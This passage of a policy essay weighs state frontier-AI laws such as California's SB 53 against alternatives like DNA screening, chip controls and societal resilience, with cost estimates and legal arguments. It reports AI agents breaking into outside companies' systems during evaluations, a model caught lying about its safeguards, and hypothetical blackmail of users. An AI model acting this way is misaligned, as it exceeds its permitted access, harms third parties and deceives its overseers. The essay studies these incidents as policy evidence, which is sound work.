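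Less burdensome alternatives can matter under the Pike test but would not matter under this doctrine, so a court could strike down a law even if nothing else protected the state's residents. Frazier accepts that if a state law falls and Congress has no power to replace it, the outcome is "no rule at all", and believes the Constitution tolerates this.

The doctrine is Frazier's own synthesis, and Frazier admits that each test rests on a handful of cases. Buck is a dormant Commerce Clause case, so Pork Producers might have weakened it too. But Frazier argues that the justices in 2023 doubted their ability to weigh moral preferences against economic costs, and left the principles of market access and uniformity unchanged.

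The older cases pose a harder problem. Brandeis accepted that states could regulate highways for safety. Frazier also cites Hendrick v. Maryland (1915), which let Maryland require drivers from other states to register before using its roads. New York's filing requirement resembles Maryland's registration more than Washington's refusal to allow another bus line. The uniformity test is therefore the better argument against the RAISE Act. Frazier argues under that test that a company cannot train one model to satisfy several states, but none of the duties the paper lists requires a different model.

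### Physical bottlenecks

Ball's argument about where a government can intervene effectively applies to any government. In early 2024, Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* called AI "precisely the wrong layer of the production chain to target" in preventing biological attacks. Besides a recipe, an attacker needs practical skill, machines that synthesize DNA or RNA, and nearly always a substantial laboratory. A government can regulate this equipment strictly without restricting speech or research very much.

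Software is harder to contain because people can copy it freely and developers keep making it cheaper. Ball pointed to CodonBERT, a model for designing mRNA. Its developers trained it on four graphics processors worth $15,000 to $20,000 in total, and renting the same computing would have cost about $1,000. A threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover such a model. Someone planning an attack would also ignore the rules, so to stop them the government would have to remove open models and scientific data from the internet. Ball thought this would take something like China's national firewall.

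Ball proposed export controls on synthesis equipment, mandatory screening of DNA orders, and know-your-customer rules for data centers and for "cloud labs", which run experiments on instructions sent remotely. Diplomats would press other countries to do the same. That spring, while California was debating SB 1047, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that hardware was a "bigger, and much easier to police, bottleneck" than software, and praised a new federal framework for DNA synthesis screening. SB 1047 also contained a know-your-customer rule for computing providers, so it overlapped slightly with Ball's proposals.

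This is the most direct argument for an alternative, but it covers only biological and chemical weapons. Part of its factual basis has also changed. In 2024 Ball doubted that language models helped attackers much, citing a study by the research organization RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without them. By autumn 2025, after working in the Trump administration, Ball accepted in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that frontier systems could meaningfully help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology.

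Ball then proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they evaluate and reduce these risks, and said the idea built on California's law. Synthesis machines are still easier to police than software, but Ball now accepts that AI developers should have some duties. Ball still objects to prescriptive rules and to states acting separately.

### Existing law and one federal rule

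Thierer, who testified at the same hearing as Frazier, would handle ordinary harms differently from frontier risks. For ordinary harms, Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, relies on existing laws, which officials normally enforce after someone has been hurt. Thierer quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's statement that consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they do to anything else. Thierer would have Congress preempt state laws that require AI audits or impact assessments to prevent discrimination.

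Thierer proposes federal oversight of frontier models, rather than waiting for a disaster and then suing. Congress would preempt state rules and leave oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST. One reason is that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. This is a good reason to prefer federal oversight of weapons risks, where the most useful information may be secret. But Congress has not passed such a law, so a state that repealed its rules now would do so before the replacement existed.

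The critics disagree about how much Congress should ask of developers. Ball would make disclosure compulsory. Thierer would consider "light-touch" federal rules on transparency or liability. In their joint article, Frazier and Thierer want the federal center to issue guidelines similar to the California and New York standards. Yet Frazier argues in The Regulatory Review that Congress has no duty to act, and suggests that private companies might experiment with governance better than states do. At Cato, Londono (2026) says in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it preempts state law. After the November elections, Londono (2026) again called for light-touch federal regulation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*.

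Members of Congress have tried to combine the two. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also prefers action by Congress, because a lawsuit can challenge only one state law at a time. Even people who want federal rules disagree about the terms of such a bargain. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal frontier safety framework so far, but thinks that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

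They also differ over discrimination. Perault and Ramaswamy name it as a proper subject for state law, whereas Ball's bill would, for three years, bar new state discrimination laws aimed at AI developers. Both would let states enforce their general civil rights laws.

### The common argument

None of these writers sets out a complete argument for replacing training rules with other controls, but their points combine into one:

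1. To cause serious harm with an AI model, someone must also take a physical or institutional step outside it, such as ordering DNA or rejecting a job applicant.
2. A government or company can control that step.
3. Controlling it costs less than regulating AI developers.
4. The control works whichever model the person used, including a foreign or open one.

Therefore, governments should control the outside step and drop the training rules.

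Harm most clearly depends on an outside step in the cases of weapons and discrimination. A physical weapon requires materials, and a biased hiring program harms nobody until an employer uses it. A cyberattack needs a vulnerable target but may not need any purchase that a supplier could refuse. Loss of control is the hardest case for the premise that harm needs an outside step, because it can begin inside the developer's own systems.

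Whether anyone can control the step is a practical question. The relevant evidence includes how many chips get past export controls, how many dangerous orders DNA suppliers catch, how well licensing protects chemical and radioactive materials, whether likely targets of cyberattacks fix their weaknesses, and whether rejected applicants can prove discrimination.

Frazier's testimony undercuts Ball's optimism about biology by citing researchers at Georgia Tech and Yale who concluded that technical defenses against AI-assisted bioweapons rest on unfounded assumptions. One reason for concern, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, is that a buyer could split a dangerous order among several suppliers.

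A fair test of the cost premise must compare each control's total cost, to everyone who bears it, with the cost of complying with the state laws, including any delay or change to training that those laws cause. DNA screening costs AI developers almost nothing, but DNA suppliers and their customers have to pay for it. Chip controls and cybersecurity standards for hospitals also shift costs to other people.

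The argument's most attractive claim is that a control works for every model. If a supplier refuses to sell someone dangerous DNA, it makes no difference whether the buyer's advice came from a Californian model, a Chinese one or a textbook. The claim is weaker for chip controls, which cannot recall a model that anyone can already download, and for security standards at AI companies, which protect only the weights the companies keep private.

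Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the other controls are worth having, since a government could adopt them and keep its training rules too. The case for repeal also depends on Perault and Ramaswamy's claim that duties on developers add little safety, and on a government having the power and the will to adopt the other controls.

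## The case for keeping rules on developers

Supporters of the state laws think that duties on developers make people safer, and they doubt that Congress will soon pass a replacement. They include the legislators who sponsored the laws, the governors who signed them, and researchers who want several layers of protection, including safeguards at AI companies.

The bills' sponsors see the dispute as partly about who decides how much risk the public takes. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, defended "oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, said in *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), from Gounardes' office, that "we should be in charge of the future, not a handful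 of AI giants". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, complained that AI companies had fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. A city inspects a shop's kitchen before customers fall ill, whereas Perault and Ramaswamy want states to concentrate on punishing harmful uses of AI.

### What only the developer can see

Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. In April 2026, Bullock recounts, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities that it said was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. The public had to rely on Anthropic to run the right tests, understand the results and announce them. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois act in the state House, alluded to this example when Pritzker signed it into law, the news service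 Capitol News Illinois reported.

California's own advisers relied on information from AI companies. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended a policy of "trust, but verify". Their report, which Wiener's office quotes, found growing evidence that AI models could help novices with CBRN weapons and could escape control, and it cited the companies' own reports of sudden gains in capability. Getting such information early could also make the alternatives work better, since hospitals, for example, could better judge how urgently to fix their software if they knew what new models can do.

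Critics can reply that the laws leave developers with too much control over what they reveal. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) supports this reply, though the group wants stricter rules. It points out that under SB 53 a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Even honest tests before release do not always predict how a model will behave in use, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, which summarizes an international expert review.

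A duty to report problems can also discourage a company from looking for them. The framework requirement partly offsets this, because a large developer must describe how it looks for problems, and readers can notice if the description is poor. Information from developers is indispensable, but current laws only partly ensure that they provide it.

### Harms without an outside supplier

Dean Ball criticizes separate state rules, but he also co-wrote a detailed argument for regulating developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules on how people use AI cannot deal properly with deception or misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). These tendencies form during training, and users usually cannot detect them. A user may even be the victim, for example if a model blackmails the person it is supposed to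 help.

Wiener's office gives an example of what SB 53 requires developers to report. A developer puts controls on a model to stop it from helping to build a biological weapon. During routine testing, the developer catches the model lying about how well those controls work. If the lie materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, the developer must tell the state. At that point, nobody has ordered DNA or attacked a computer, so no supplier or target could have reported the danger.

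Critics can answer that a model still has to act on something outside the company to cause a catastrophe. It might need to break into a bank or find other computers to run on, and better security at those targets would help no matter which company had lost control of its model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) includes loss of control among the dangers that society can prepare for in this way. This is a good reason to strengthen likely targets, but a bank's defenders would see the problem only once the attack began, while the developer might see warning signs months earlier.

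The strength of this argument depends on how likely such behavior is. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that experts disagreed about whether deception in experiments predicted behavior in practice. The danger became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation.

### Alternatives that are not in force

A state that repealed its law would give up an existing protection for alternatives that might never be adopted. At the Illinois signing, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen said that legislators were "not willing to wait for Congress to act". *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the California governor's office, likewise describes the law as filling a gap left by the federal government. State Senator Jerry McNerney called Washington "unable or unwilling"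 to assess AI's risks, in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The gap extends beyond federal AI law. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, warns that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. The argument applies less to discrimination law and export controls on chips, because officials already enforce them. For those, the question is how well they work.

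Many of the duties in the state laws have not taken effect yet, so a government that acted now might have some of the alternatives running by the time they do. If the alternatives are better, their absence is a reason to adopt them. Critics also dispute that urgency justifies broad rules. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026) argues for limiting new governance to clear market failures and to cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development. FINRA is the private body that oversees US stockbrokers.

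Some of the sponsors' examples strengthen this reply. Didech said the harms were not theoretical, and mentioned an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a municipal water utility that involved AI systems. A shooting by a person falls outside the Illinois act's definition of catastrophic risk, and the attack on the utility may as well. Better security at water utilities would have addressed that attack more directly than a published framework would.

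### Disclosure as the lighter option

Supporters also argue that legislators have already chosen the less burdensome measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills shifted from liability toward transparency after the fight over SB 1047. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish and, according to Wiener's office, creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. In New York, Hochul opened negotiations over the RAISE Act with a text that copied SB 53 almost word for word. Legislative leaders then restored some of the bill's strength, City & State (2025) reported. Industry lobbyists had pushed for a text closer to California's because they wanted state laws to match, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

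Two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state House unanimously. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard, under the name "reverse federalism". Legislators estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market. The companies' support suggests that they find the burden tolerable, though it does not show that the laws work.

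The critics' best answer is that many small burdens can add up to a large one. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin calls this "the 50-state tollbooth problem" and compares it to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. But the three states' laws are nearly identical so far, which lets a company reuse most of its compliance work.

A light law may also become stricter. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, wants the next step to include outside judgments about when a model is ready for release. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute describes some of California's disclosure laws as retreats from stricter regulation and hopes that later rules will go further. TechNet, an industry group, already objects that Illinois's audit requirement calls for "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.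 These are reasons to examine each new requirement, but not to count a possible future release ban against today's reporting rules.

A light burden on developers is also less of an advantage if the laws achieve very little. Supporters therefore need some evidence that developers' safeguards prevent harms that the other controls would miss.

### When layers of protection add up

Researchers often describe safety measures as layers, each of which stops some of the attempts that get past the others. Experts at a January 2026 meeting on AI and biology agreed on the value of layered defenses that include both safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds a layer for AI agents connected to biological databases or laboratory equipment, because these tools can give a model abilities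 that it lacks by itself.

Suppose that 100 people try to make a biological weapon with help from an AI model, and that DNA synthesis screening stops 90 of them. If safeguards on the model would stop 80 percent of the other 10, 2 remain. Safeguards alone would have left 20. This assumes that attempts that get past the screening are no more likely than others to get past the safeguards.

If the 10 attempts that beat the screening also beat the safeguards, all 10 remain. This could happen if they all came from skilled attackers who knew how to deceive both the DNA supplier and the model. The safeguards would still stop 80 attempts, but the screening would have stopped those anyway.

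Model safeguards and DNA screening might also interact. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* warns that future AI systems may help attackers get around screening. Suppose a model's help lowers the share of attempts that screening stops to 70 percent. With screening alone, 30 of 100 attempts get through. If safeguards limit that help to 20 attackers, screening stops 14 of them and 6 get through.

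| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Left by screening alone | Left by safeguards alone | Left by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Whatever beats screening also beats safeguards | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| A model's help weakens screening | 30 | 20 | 6 |

One measure can replace another to the extent that it stops the same attempts. If they stop different attempts, keeping both adds protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about AI safety techniques. Ten independent techniques that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures always coincided, all ten would fail together a tenth of the time. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and tentatively concluded that many share weaknesses. They regard governance controls as a promising addition because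 these differ so much from the technical methods.

It also matters which measures a state already has. A state that had neither and could choose only one would do better with screening, at least if a model's help did not weaken the screening. If a state already had screening, adding safeguards would stop anywhere from zero to 24 more attempts in these examples.

Estimates exist only for DNA screening and developer safeguards combined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent if DNA suppliers had to screen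 orders and customers and developers had to keep their model weights private and protect their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards). The published summary gives no figure for screening or developer safeguards alone, so these forecasts do not show whether screening would be enough.

They also assume much stronger safeguards than the state laws require. No state requires developers to keep weights private or to meet a particular standard for resisting jailbreaks. A law should be judged by how much it improves on what companies would do anyway. If companies would voluntarily stop 75 percent of attempts, and a law raised that to 80 percent, the number left after screening in the independent example would fall from 2.5 to 2. Critics can therefore accept the case for layers and still doubt that state laws add much.

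### Middle positions

Some writers accept duties on developers but would limit or redesign them. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Bailey argues that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. His position supports much of what the three states have done, though not SB 1047's release ban.

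Ball and Ramakrishnan would change the rules to cover large companies based on their spending, regardless of the computing used to train any one model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They take no position on how strict the duties should be.

Supporters of rules on developers mainly argue that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computing power on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. Training compute is also hard to count. Legislators have to decide whether the total includes failed training runs or the computing used to generate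 artificial training data, and two states might count the same model's compute differently.

Some dangers also come from the company rather than from any one model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a foreign government might steal a valuable training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where one bad decision can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulating drugs one at a time makes sense.

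The enacted laws already go partway toward this proposal, because most duties fall on companies with large revenues and cover matters such as security and internal use. But a company that spent $2 billion a year on research would avoid most of the duties if it had little revenue, and all of them if it never trained a model above the compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that rules on use are always lighter. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affected decisions about jobs and services. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is a strong objection to requiring preventive paperwork from every user of AI, but a much weaker one to suing an employer who has discriminated.

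Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give more attention to everyone outside the AI companies. They want a broad set of defenses, of which safe models are only one part and societal resilience is, in their view, the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so rules for a few developers cannot be enough. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* explains that resilience could involve avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it, or repairing the damage. A water utility, for instance, could keep its most important pumps off the internet, monitor the rest for intruders, and train its staff to run the system by hand after an attack.

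Kapoor and colleagues present resilience as part of a larger set of defenses, so their argument supports the alternatives but not repeal. They also expect people and organizations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves, which suggests that utilities and hospitals will need time to build their defenses. Slow adoption of AI would limit the danger in the meantime, but Pendleton and colleagues warn that adoption in critical infrastructure is already ahead of the safeguards.

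## What the state rules cost and whether they change training

Whether an alternative is less burdensome than the state laws depends on what those laws cost, and the evidence on that is patchy. California's agencies have estimated their own expenses in some detail, but the legislature's fiscal estimates for SB 53 leave out costs to developers, who have most of the duties under the law.

### Costs to governments

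The Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) examined SB 53 as it stood in July 2025. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Separately from any regulation of developers, the Government Operations Agency expected to spend $2.5 million planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster proposed in the same bill.

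The July text would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and required outside audits from 2030, but the law that Newsom signed does neither. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) nevertheless repeated the committee's numbers for the September text. The cost is probably still roughly a few million dollars a year.

AB 1018, the bill on automated decisions, would cost governments far more, because they use such systems themselves. A county that screens job applicants with software would be a deployer under the bill, with duties to notify people, hear appeals and in some cases pay for audits. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) collected these estimates from public bodies:

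| Bill | Who would pay | First-year or one-off cost | Later yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Department of Justice | $1.1 million | $2 million |
| SB 53 | Government Operations Agency (CalCompute plan) | $2.5 million | None |
| AB 1018 | University of California's health system | $42 million | $24 million |
| AB 1018 | State Controller's Office | $1.4 million in each of two years | $761,000 |
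| AB 1018 | Civil Rights Department | $2.2 million | $2.1 million |
| AB 1018 | Local agencies together | No separate figure | Possibly hundreds of millions |
| AB 1018 | State agencies together | No separate figure | Possibly hundreds of millions |

The largest cost estimates are the least certain. The State Water Board feared that the bill's definition of automated decision systems would cover Excel workbooks, and expected to spend millions of dollars a year. The prison department thought it had no such systems and expected no immediate cost, unless the definition included the risk scores it already uses for parolees. Senators amended the bill again in September 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, so the estimates are for an earlier version.

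Opponents presented the cost estimates as more certain than they were. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Vote No on AB 1018* (2025) warned of nearly $80 million in costs for four state bodies and "billions" for business. The $80 million figure seems to combine one-time and yearly costs, since the university health system's two figures alone total $66 million. The committee's fiscal estimates cover only public bodies, so they don't support the claim of "billions" for business.

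### Costs to developers

Developers' costs under the frontier laws have to be inferred. New York's and Illinois's acts are not yet in force, so companies have spent money only on preparing for them. New York will charge large developers for the office that supervises them. If that office costs $2 million a year, as much as California's Department of Justice expected to spend, and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000.

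The yearly audit in Illinois will probably cost more than any other duty, because it takes an outside firm's time as well as the company's own. No developer has yet bought one under the act, since the requirement starts in 2028.

A law's burden includes only the spending that a company would not have done without it. SB 53's sponsors told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The three laws also overlap so much that George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center describes them as one coherent compliance regime. Complying with all three should therefore cost much less than triple the cost of complying with one.

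Some widely quoted cost figures concern other laws. A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems, and that California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. Its main example is a hiring tool that has to satisfy different rules in California, Colorado and New York City. A company that trains a frontier model has few duties in common with a small business that handles customer data, so neither figure is much use for estimating the cost of SB 53.

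### Which duties could change a training run

Frazier's argument that one state's rules reshape training for the whole country depends on what each duty makes a developer do.

| Duty | Could it alter training? | Could it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No | No |
| Follow that framework | Yes, if the company promised limits on training | Yes, if the company promised tests or safeguards first |
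| Publish a transparency report with each new model | No | Briefly, if the report is late |
| Report incidents and summarize internal risk assessments | No | No |
| Keep a current filing and pay the fee (New York, Illinois) | Only if the company fails to file | Only if the company fails to file |
| Pass a yearly audit (Illinois) | Not directly | Not directly |
| Evaluate a decision system before release (AB 1018, proposed) | Probably, if the evaluation finds a problem | Yes |
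| Meet safety conditions before training and release (SB 1047, vetoed) | Yes | Yes |

Most of the duties in force require only documents. Perault and Ramaswamy are right that a developer could not publish an account of its model's risks in New York alone, because the model is the same everywhere. But a company can post the same framework for all 50 states without changing the model.

A developer's duty to follow its framework could affect training, but revising an inconvenient promise in it would usually cost less than retraining a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains that SB 53 leaves risk management to developers so that the evidence they disclose can inform later policy. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, praises the law for requiring disclosure rather than imposing technical requirements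 or approval before release.

A threshold can also change training by giving a company that planned to use slightly more than 10^26 operations a reason to use slightly fewer and stay outside the law. Perault and Ramaswamy made a similar complaint about the original RAISE Act, whose threshold counted a company's training costs wherever it incurred them. The incentive is small for developers with less than $500 million in revenue, because they would face only the lighter duties.

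They also worry that developers who must assess risks, but not benefits, will hold back useful products. This could happen if a company feared bad publicity from its own report. But none of the three laws requires a company to withhold a model because its risks look high.

AB 1018 fits the critics' argument better. A developer would have to evaluate a hiring tool before first selling it and every year afterwards, and record whether disparate impacts were likely, whether they were necessary, and whether it had considered alternatives. A developer that found a problem would often retrain the tool. Perault and Ramaswamy note that the bill was not limited to systems developed or used in California. But a hiring tool can be a small program, and its developer could sell a separate California version far more easily than OpenAI could train a second frontier model.

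SB 1047 would have affected training most. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI goes too Far* (2024) criticized a May 2024 version of the bill, under which a developer could avoid the main duties if, before training a model, it certified under penalty of perjury that the model was safe. The paper objected that nobody can always know a model's abilities in advance. It accepted that security duties might reasonably apply before a large training run, but argued that safety certification should wait until release at the earliest.

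### What developers have done under SB 53

The first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said the framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with that rating, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

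OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human help. It conceded to Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. OpenAI had written the disputed commitment itself. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the duty under SB 53 was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

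An outside group raised the alarm because no official checks each release. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in 2025 that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The lack of routine checks keeps costs low for the state and developers, but makes breaches easier to miss.

The second test came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state decided that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The threshold mostly concerns events that kill or injure people or cause a catastrophe. The law imposed almost no burden in this case and produced almost no information about the kind of event its supporters feared.

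Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three similar cases, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said at a legislative hearing on 10 August (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, and the models, apparently treating this as part of the exercise, broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic halted the testing, told the organizations and asked an outside group to review what had happened. SB 53 did not require any of this unless Anthropic had committed to it in its own framework.

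Nobody outside the government can yet count the incidents that developers have reported, because the act exempts the reports from California's public records law, according to its text on Counsel Stack. The Office of Emergency Services' first anonymized summary to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

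The best-known delay of a model in 2026 had causes other than the state laws. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos in April. Guru told the hearing that Anthropic released it publicly in June, as Fable 5, with safeguards that block dangerous requests or pass them to a weaker model. According to CSIS, the federal government used export controls on 12 June to block access to both models for people who were not US citizens. That order restricted who could use a model far more than anything in the state laws does.

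The break-in also changed the politics. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In its statement, OpenAI called for amendments to "expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which CalMatters described as reviving parts of SB 1047 (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

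The resulting recommendations, which the Governor of California announced on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would apply directly to training. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Officials could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. They could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

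A developer could not limit such a cap to its Californian customers, because the cap would apply to research on models that everyone later uses. These recommendations are still only proposals. If the legislature adopts them, Frazier's objection will be much stronger than it is against SB 53, and the cost of compliance will need a new estimate.

### Small firms and open models

Critics often say that regulation hurts startups most, since a company with three lawyers must read the same statute as one with 300. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law which found that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent after the law took effect, compared with less than 5 percent for large ones. A fixed cost could produce this pattern. A compliance cost of $1 million a year is 10 percent of revenue for a company with $10 million in revenue, and 0.2 percent for one with $500 million.

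The frontier laws avoid most of this effect with their thresholds. Under SB 53, a startup below the compute threshold has no duties, and one that crosses it but stays below the revenue threshold doesn't need a framework. Few small companies are likely to cross even the compute threshold on their own, since the Foundation for American Innovation estimated in 2024 that training at that scale requires hundreds of millions of dollars in capital. But a startup with a large parent company may lose the revenue exemption because its affiliates' revenues count toward the threshold.

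The study is better evidence about AB 1018, because Europe's privacy law covers companies of almost every size that handle personal data, and the bill's definition of a developer also has no minimum size. It includes any person, company or agency that produces a covered decision system. A five-person firm selling software to landlords could have to pay for the same kind of evaluation as a large vendor.

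Open models raise a different problem, because their developers lose control of them on release. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down a model and all its copies. The Foundation for American Innovation thought only a closed model could meet that requirement. The version that passed limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Perault and Ramaswamy similarly feared that New York could block an open model for the whole country under the original RAISE Act.

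The enacted laws let a large company publish an open model if it also publishes the required documents. The company must report a critical incident only after discovering it, and it may never learn of incidents that occur when other people run the model on their own computers. The laws therefore place a light burden on developers of open models, but they also produce less information about those models than about models that companies run on their own servers.

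### A comparison with the pork case

One way to judge the burden is to calculate how much compliance would have to cost to match the harm alleged in Pork Producers. Perault and Ramaswamy point to the 9.2 percent figure in Chief Justice Roberts's dissent. For a large developer at the bottom of SB 53's range, with $500 million in yearly revenue, 9.2 percent of revenue is $46 million.

The present duties seem unlikely to cost $46 million. That would pay for 92 people working all year on frameworks, reports and filings, even at $500,000 per employee, a deliberately high guess that includes overheads. It is also 23 times what California's Department of Justice expected to spend each year on SB 53, although checking documents costs less than writing them. An audit and New York's fee might add a few million dollars. Even a total of $10 million would be 2 percent of this developer's revenue, and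 a much smaller share for a company that earns billions.

Delay could cost more than paperwork. Suppose a new model would raise the same developer's revenue by 20 percent, or $100 million a year. Each week of delay would then cost about $1.9 million, and 24 weeks would cost about $46 million. The enacted laws are unlikely to delay a model that long, but a requirement for state approval before release might.

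The comparison with pork is only rough, because 9.2 percent of revenue is not the same as a 9.2 percent price increase. Perault and Ramaswamy call Roberts's figure a price increase, but it was the producers' estimate of how much their costs would rise at the farm. The three measures can give very different answers for the same developer:

- If it spends $1 billion a year, twice what it earns, a 9.2 percent rise in costs comes to $92 million.
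- A burden of 9.2 percent of revenue comes to $46 million, which the developer pays unless it can charge customers more.
- If it raises prices by 9.2 percent and sales fall by 5 percent, its revenue grows by about $19 million, and its customers pay the higher price.

Compliance costs also grow differently in the two industries. A farmer who must give each pig more room pays more for every extra pig, while an AI developer can use the same safety framework for a thousand customers or a hundred million. The compliance cost per customer therefore falls as an AI company grows, unless the state starts to regulate training itself.

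## Controls on chips and cloud computing

Training a frontier model has usually taken tens of thousands of specialized chips, which are much easier to track than software. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. A single chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system, which links dozens of chips, weighs nearly two tonnes. Outsiders can also estimate how many chips reach the market. According to *Our latest work*, a running collection of data from the research organization Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, which together have as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s.

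A government that controls chips can influence who builds a powerful model before the model exists. But the same chips have many other uses, so a strict rule on them also affects many buyers who will never train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta, together probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing power.

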